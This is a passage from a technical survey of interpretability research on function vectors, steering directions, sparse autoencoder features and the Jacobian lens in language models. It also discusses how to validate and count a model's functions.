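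These results come from one model and two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour, not from function vectors. A label-free search has no contrasting answers to compare, but an experimenter could still apply the same idea by adding a candidate vector to many prompts and checking whether the changes at the target layer point in similar directions. If they don't, the vector probably does different things on different prompts.

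### An objective that the wrong direction can satisfy

An earlier method shows why label-free searches need such tests. Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search in 2022 to find what a model represents as true. It uses pairs of statements, $x^+$, which answers a question with "yes", and $x^-$, which answers it with "no". A probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, gives each statement a probability $p$ of being true. Training minimises

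$$\big(p(x^+)+p(x^-)-1\big)^2+\min\big(p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero if one of them is 0. The objective doesn't use correct answers, although Mack and Turner note that the method still needs carefully constructed pairs.

Any yes-or-no property of the question satisfies this objective as well as truth does. For example, a probe could output 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. Its loss would be zero, even though its outputs don't depend on which answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues proved the general result in 2023. They also found that adding irrelevant words to the prompts could make the search find a probe that detected those words instead of the truth. The loss didn't reveal the problem, and they saw it only when they compared the probe with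 known labels.

Im and Li found a similar failure with a simpler objective, finding the direction along which activations vary most, which doesn't require knowing which answers show a behaviour. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, this direction was nearly orthogonal to the one that separated answers that showed the behaviour from those that didn't. Looking for large variation or a large effect on later layers may lead to a useful direction, but neither is enough to tell which property the direction represents.

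### Which tests each method has passed

The table covers the methods described so far. No reported experiment compares the vectors found by a search without a task list to labelled function vectors for the same tasks.

| Method | Where labels enter | Passed, at least in part | No known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors trained to change later layers (Mack and Turner) | Choice of prompt; reading the outputs | New prompts; addition; two planted behaviours, with a third missed | Counted comparison with random vectors; ablation; function vectors |
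| Deep causal transcoding (Mack) | Prompts of one kind; scores or correct answers used to pick the vector | New prompts; addition; planted lock; ablation of averaged vectors | Presence in ordinary activations; function vectors |
| Jacobian singular vectors (*Power Steering*) | Choice of prompt; accuracy used to pick the layers | New prompts; addition; presence in ordinary activations | Ablation; planted behaviours; function vectors |
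| Vectors that imitate another vector (Goldman-Wetzler and Turner) | The starting vector; reading the outputs | New prompts; addition | Presence in ordinary activations; ablation |
| Browsing sparse autoencoder features (Templeton and colleagues) | A person recognised the addition feature | Presence in ordinary activations; addition on one prompt | Success rate on new prompts; function vectors |
| Cleaning task vectors into features (Kharlapenko and colleagues) | Prompts, search and ranking | Presence in web text; addition; ablation | Random dictionary; planted behaviours |
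| Features active before answers (Hoang and colleagues) | Prompts sorted by task | Ablation against similar features | Addition to prompts without examples; planted behaviours |
| Deviations from average attention (Adler and colleagues) | None for ranking heads on web text; task examples for making vectors | Addition on new queries; comparison with random heads; partial overlap with published function-vector heads | Vectors from unlabelled text; planted behaviours |
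| Gradient clusters (Michaud and colleagues) | Reading the clusters | Rough recovery of a known distribution of planted skills | Conversion into steering vectors |
| Gradient atoms (Rosser) | Fine-tuning data made of named tasks; choice of five atoms | Addition and subtraction on new questions, strongly for one atom | Random weight changes; conversion into activation vectors |
| Causal differentiating concepts (Goyal and colleagues) | A class for each prompt; known concepts used to tune settings | Recovery of planted factors | Addition; ablation |
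| Adapters trained to answer differently (forum experiment) | Choice of prompts; ranking by a language model | Addition on new prompts, for some vectors | Baseline for the judge; random vectors; ablation; planted behaviours |

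## How many functions a model implements

Counting a model's functions requires a rule for deciding when two directions are the same function. Without one, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner's results could mean that a small chat model has one way of writing code or more than 800. Different reasonable rules can give different totals for the same vectors.

### Four rules for sameness

- Same direction: the vectors have a high cosine similarity at the source layer, for example above 0.9.
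- Same downstream effect: the vectors cause similar changes at a later layer.
- Same components: the vectors depend on the same parts of the model, such as the same attention heads.
- Same behaviour: the model gives the same answers with either vector, on all inputs.

Suppose a search finds five vectors that each make a model turn "hot" into "cold". The table lists invented properties for each vector. A column's rule treats vectors with the same number in that column as the same.

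| Vector | Direction | Downstream effect | Components | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (antonyms of all words and phrases) |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 (antonyms of adjectives only) |
| E | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 (antonyms of single words but not phrases) |
| Functions counted | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

If the comparisons were exact and covered every input, counting by vector would always give at least as many functions as counting by downstream effect, which would give at least as many as counting by behaviour. This is because vectors with the same direction and length have the same effect downstream, and vectors with the same effect on every token at a later layer lead to the same answers. Counting by components can give more or fewer functions than the other methods. Todd and colleagues built all their GPT-J vectors from the same ten heads, so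 a rule based only on those heads would count antonyms, capital cities and past tenses as one function.

In practice, nobody can test every input, and two different functions can give the same answers on a small test. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. If the answer for [2, 5] is 2 and the answer for [4, 3] is 4, the task could be to choose the even number or the first number. Someone who compared a vector for each task only on lists like these, where the first number is the only even one, would count one function, but testing [1, 6] would show that there are two. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the even number 94 per cent of the time after unambiguous examples, but never after ambiguous ones. The test counts choosing the first number as an error, although it fits the ambiguous examples equally well.

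### Instructions and examples

A prompt can specify a task with examples or with an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested whether both produce the same function vector. They used 50 datasets, nearly all from Todd and colleagues. They had a large model write instructions for each task and kept the five that worked best. They then ranked attention heads by average indirect effect, as in the original method, but replaced the shuffled examples with uninformative text of similar length. This text was random tokens, passages from Wikipedia or instructions for other tasks.

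In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts without an instruction from below 20 per cent to above 50. But they came mostly from different heads than the vectors from examples. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had 7 in common in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. Two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average, so the two mechanisms partly overlap.

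A cut-off at 20 heads can make the mechanisms look more separate than they are, because a head outside the top 20 may still contribute. Davidson and colleagues also measured each set of heads on the other kind of prompt. These are the average effects on the probability of the correct answer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Heads | Effect on prompts with examples | Effect on prompts with instructions |
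|---|---|---|
| Top 20 for examples | 0.0147 | 0.0019 |
| Top 20 for instructions | 0.0037 | 0.0067 |
| Median head | 0.000003 | 0.00001 |

Both sets of heads have a much larger effect than a typical head on either kind of prompt, although the four shared heads may account for much of this. Davidson and colleagues conclude that instruction heads are more useful for examples than example heads are for instructions, since the effect is 0.0037 in the first case and 0.0019 in the second. But the best heads for examples also have larger effects than the best heads for instructions. The difference disappears when the effects are measured against the best score on each kind of prompt, because instruction heads reach 25 per cent of it on examples and example heads reach 28 per cent of it on instructions. The accuracy tests support the conclusion better, since vectors built from instruction heads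 and example activations mostly did better than vectors built from example heads and instruction activations.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests they contain different information. But for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain comes from steering more strongly. Davidson and colleagues accept that their method could have missed a common representation.

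Yang, Li and colleagues found a candidate by decoding each attention head's output into vocabulary tokens and looking for tokens that describe the task, such as "opposite" or "reverse" for antonyms. They call a head a lexical task head if, in at least 10 per cent of prompts, one of its top ten tokens is on a list of words for the task. Over 17 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73 per cent of a task's lexical heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples.

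These heads also affect the answers. Putting their average outputs into prompts that didn't specify a task recovered between about 10 and 90 per cent of performance, depending on the task. Outputs from a related task didn't have the same effect, even though related tasks share many heads. One head's output decodes to "cities" when the task is to name capitals and to "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. The same head can therefore add different information for different tasks, which is another reason not to count functions by components alone.

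Yang, Li and colleagues report that the lexical heads are largely separate from the top 20 function-vector heads, but they don't say how many overlap. The comparison is also uneven because they chose the function-vector heads for all tasks together and the lexical heads for each task separately. Requiring only one matching word in ten is a lenient test. A head that produces "cities" might only promote a category of answers, though this is less likely for "opposite", which is rarely the answer to an antonym question.

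The model therefore seems to represent antonyms in at least two ways, though these could be two stages of one process. Yang, Li and colleagues propose that lexical heads determine which fact other heads retrieve, and they found that strengthening the lexical heads made more of those other heads produce the right answer. If function-vector heads carry out a different stage of the same process, counting the two kinds of head separately would count one function twice, as would counting Gemma's antonym detector and antonym executor separately.

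### How many directions fit

A 4,096-dimensional residual stream has room for only 4,096 orthogonal directions, but for many more if they can overlap, as Mack pointed out. How many more depends on how much overlap the model can tolerate. For two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, the probability that their cosine similarity is above $\varepsilon$ or below $-\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. A set of $N$ vectors has fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs. The expected number of pairs that overlap too much is therefore below 1 if

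$$N\le e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

and in that case at least one set of $N$ vectors has no such pair. For $d=4{,}096$ this gives:

| Largest overlap allowed (cosine) | Smallest angle | Directions that certainly fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 4,096 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 28,000 |
| 0.2 | 78° | $6\times10^{17}$ |
| 0.3 | 73° | $10^{40}$ |

Overlap becomes a problem when many directions are active at once. Suppose a layer reads the strength of one direction while 300 others are active, all with strength 1. Random directions in this space typically overlap by 1/64, so the others add noise of about $\sqrt{300}/64=0.27$ to a signal of 1. With 5,000 active directions, the noise would be 1.1, more than the signal itself. A model can therefore store a huge number of directions if it uses only a few at a time.

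These figures are capacities, meaning how many directions a model has room for. The total of roughly 262,000 directions for the algorithm by Ding and colleagues is also a capacity, and it leaves out a constant factor. A model with room for $10^{40}$ directions might use only a few hundred.

### Directions that matter downstream

Counting the directions that affect later layers is one way to get closer to the number a model actually uses. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which averages the Jacobian from one layer to the last over many texts and token positions. The singular values of this average rank directions by their effect on the last layer. Finding only 500 large singular values would not necessarily mean that only 500 directions matter.

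Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, explain why that conclusion would be wrong. Let $\bar J$ be the averaged Jacobian and $v$ a unit vector. They show that

$$\|\bar J v\|=a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

where $a(v)$ is the average size of the response to a small push along $v$. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_\tau(v)$ measures how consistent the response is across later token positions, and $\rho_c(v)$ how consistent it is across contexts. A direction with a large effect gets a low score if the effect keeps changing.

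Opposite effects cancel, as they do in deep causal transcoding. A push that moves the final activations by 10 in one text and by −10 in another therefore ranks below one that moves them by 1 in both. Mack and Turner's objective with $p=2$ and $q=1$ avoids this by summing squared effects.

The averaged Jacobian is likely to underrate functions because their effects vary between contexts. An antonym direction, for example, should push the model towards "cold" after "hot" and towards "small" after "big". If its effects in 100 contexts each had length 1 and were orthogonal, their average would have length 0.1. If a direction instead had the same effect of length 1 in every context, such as making the model talk about weddings, the average would also have length 1. This gap might be smaller if the effects were measured at a middle layer, before the model has computed the particular answer.

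In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues also found that the singular values of the average Jacobian looked clearly different from those of individual Jacobians. They proved that a direction favoured by the average can explain almost none or almost all of the variation in activations. This is another reason to doubt Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the null space, which relied on that variation.

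In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) computed the averaged Jacobian for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B from 1,000 short prompts. Its singular values fell quickly, and the researchers kept the top 1,536 of 2,304 directions to improve sparse autoencoders. They also tried cut-offs from 768 to 1,792. They don't claim that exactly 1,536 directions matter, and warn that the discarded ones may still carry meaning or be important in some contexts.

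Even a steep fall in the singular values doesn't provide a natural cut-off. If the $k$-th singular value were $1/k$, the first 6 directions would account for 90 per cent of the total squared effect, the first 59 for 99 per cent, and about the first 480 for 99.9 per cent, so the count would depend on the percentage chosen.

### Dictionaries that change with size and seed

A sparse autoencoder has a definite number of features only because the experimenter chooses the size of its dictionary. A larger dictionary would be closer to a true list if it contained the smaller one's features plus some that the smaller one had missed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some added information that the smaller dictionary lacked, while others captured information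 it already had and could replace its existing features.

They also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, to see whether features have parts. A feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. A larger dictionary can therefore contain combinations of basic features as well as new basic features, so we can't infer the number of basic features from its size.

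In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries of the same size on the same data, changing only the random seed. For one part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the 131,000 features in a dictionary appeared with both seeds. Some types of autoencoder were more stable across seeds than others. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way of breaking up activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

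A feature that appears with only one seed may still be real. One dictionary might have a single feature for antonyms, while another has separate features for opposites of size and opposites of temperature. Both could describe the same activations well. Comparing their features one by one would show little overlap, even if the dictionaries contained almost the same information.

### A long list or a few parts

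Some researchers expect the full list of functions to be very long. Michaud and colleagues' theory that the use of skills follows a power law implies a great many rare skills. Some knowledge also has to be stored item by item, because a model can't work out from the word "Kenya" that the capital is Nairobi. Most of the strong task features in Gemma 1 2B helped with only one task, as one would expect if each task had its own function.

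Alternatively, a model may have fewer parts and combine them as needed. A hundred parts, used three at a time, would allow 161,700 combinations, so a small set of parts could produce a very large number of behaviours. Todd and colleagues sometimes made a working function vector by adding and subtracting others. Yang, Li and colleagues found something similar for two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a national park lies. They identified lexical heads for "country" and for "capital" separately. Activating both sets recovered 12 to 50 per cent of performance across three such tasks. This supports the idea of reusable parts but leaves at least half of the performance unexplained.

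Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found stored tasks and a more general procedure in the same model. They trained small transformers on sequences that follow a hidden rule. In the simplest case, each sequence records the rolls of a biased die, and the die is the task. The task vector $\theta_k$ is the average activation after many rolls of die $k$, minus the average over all the dice. In the middle layers, the activation after $t$ rolls was approximately

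$$\mathbf h_t\approx\boldsymbol\mu_t+\sum_k\beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k+\boldsymbol\nu_{s_t}$$

where $\boldsymbol\mu_t$ is the average activation at that position and $\boldsymbol\nu_{s_t}$ encodes the latest roll. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ add up to 1, and they closely matched the probability that the sequence came from each die. If the rolls so far make one die 70 per cent likely and two others 20 and 10 per cent likely, the activation contains their task vectors in about those proportions. When the experimenters replaced the weights with random ones, the model's predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture, so the weights influence the output.

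Three task vectors form a triangle, and different points in the triangle give different predictions. A search that counted every distinct behaviour as a separate function could therefore report dozens of functions in a model that had stored only three.

The models could also predict dice that they had never seen, as long as the training data contained enough different dice. For these, they used directions nearly orthogonal to the plane of the main task vectors. To check, Yan and colleagues removed each set of directions and measured how much of the benefit of seeing earlier rolls disappeared:

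| Directions removed | Benefit lost, main dice (%) | Benefit lost, new dice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main task vectors | 211 | 12 |
| Directions used for new dice | 4 | 96 |

A value above 100 means that the predictions became worse than those made without any earlier rolls. The two sets of directions serve different purposes. Those used for new dice record statistics of the sequence, such as how often each face has come up. Five probabilities are enough to describe any six-sided die, because the sixth follows from them. A model that estimates these five can predict infinitely many dice with one procedure, so a list of its procedures would need only one entry for all of them.

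It is less clear whether large language models work this way. In 12 pretrained models, Yan and colleagues compared ordinary word tasks with unnatural variants made by altering the input word or the answer. As the number of examples grew, activations on ordinary tasks moved towards the right task vector, while those on the variants stayed nearly orthogonal to all the task vectors. But they only observed these activations and didn't intervene on them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any unrelated vector is nearly orthogonal to a given plane, so another ordinary task might look as new as the variants do.

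Some tasks may have no task vector, so a count of task vectors would miss the model's ability to do them. When Yan and colleagues hid strings of balanced brackets among random tokens, the model's activations encoded the whole string so far, and no fixed vector summarised the task.

Other tasks may need more than one vector. If a task vector is a blend of the examples in the prompt, as *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* conjectures, it can do no more than a single example could. In a simplified transformer, one example only lets the model apply a map of the form $W=\mathbf a\mathbf b^{\top}$, which turns every input into a multiple of $\mathbf a$. If this map has to turn $\mathbf x$ into $\mathbf y$ and $\mathbf y$ into $\mathbf x$, both must be multiples of $\mathbf a$, so $\mathbf y=c\,\mathbf x$ and $\mathbf x=c\,\mathbf y$. Then $c^2=1$, so the map can only copy its input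 or reverse its sign.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* tested this prediction on Llama-7B with tasks that go both ways, such as turning lower-case letters into capitals and capitals into lower case. Accuracy in per cent:

| Task | Vector, one way | Vector, other way | Vector, both ways | Ten examples, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and capitals | 91 | 99 | 55 | 100 |
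| English and French | 84 | 70 | 35 | 54 |
| Singular and plural | 78 | 89 | 51 | 76 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 98 | 100 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 73 | 83 |

The result is clearest for letters. With the vector for switching case in both directions, the model could produce the right letter but not reliably in the right case. The model switches case perfectly when given examples, and judged by behaviour, this is one function. A catalogue of single extracted vectors would include upper-casing and lower-casing but not case-switching.

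The theory allows exceptions for copying and for antonyms, if an antonym's encoding counts as the original word's with its sign reversed. This is only roughly true of antonyms, because "hot" and "cold" have much in common and their encodings are unlikely to be opposite in every respect. The derivation also assumes a much simpler kind of attention than Llama's. The test only covers extracted vectors. In other experiments, vectors trained by gradient descent have succeeded where extracted ones failed, so a single vector for switching case may still exist.

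### Estimating the total from two searches

Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The same calculation could estimate how many functions two searches have missed. Suppose that one search finds 60 functions, another finds 50, and 30 are in both. The second search found half of the first one's functions. If it also found half of all functions, its 50 imply a total of 100. In general, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ functions found and $m$ shared, the estimate is

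$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}=\frac{60\times50}{30}=100$$

This assumes that finding a function with one search doesn't make it any more likely that the other will find it. In reality, both searches will probably find the easy functions and miss the hard ones. Suppose that the model has 40 easy functions and 360 hard ones:

| | Number in the model | Found by search 1 | Found by search 2 | Expected in both |
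|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy functions | 40 | 36 | 32 | 28.8 |
| Hard functions | 360 | 24 | 18 | 1.2 |
| Total | 400 | 60 | 50 | 30 |

The searches produce exactly the same figures as before, but the true total is 400. If $p$ and $q$ are the chances that each search finds a given function, the expected overlap is

$$m=N\big(\bar p\,\bar q+\mathrm{cov}(p,q)\big)$$

where $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ are averages over all functions. The estimate is right only if the covariance is zero. A positive covariance makes it too low, as in the table. A negative one makes it too high, which could happen if one search favours behaviours that change the whole reply and the other favours ones that change a single word. Functions that neither search can find add to the true total without leaving any trace in the data.

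The estimate also depends on the rule for counting two functions as the same, since that rule determines how many functions the searches share. A strict rule that matched only 10 would raise the estimate to 300, while a loose rule that matched 45 would lower it to 67.

The formula can give misleading results. Two of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries, with 131,000 features each and 30 per cent in common, give an estimate of about 437,000 features. But the experimenter chooses the size of the dictionaries. If the shared proportion stayed at 30 per cent, doubling both sizes would double the estimate without any change in the model.
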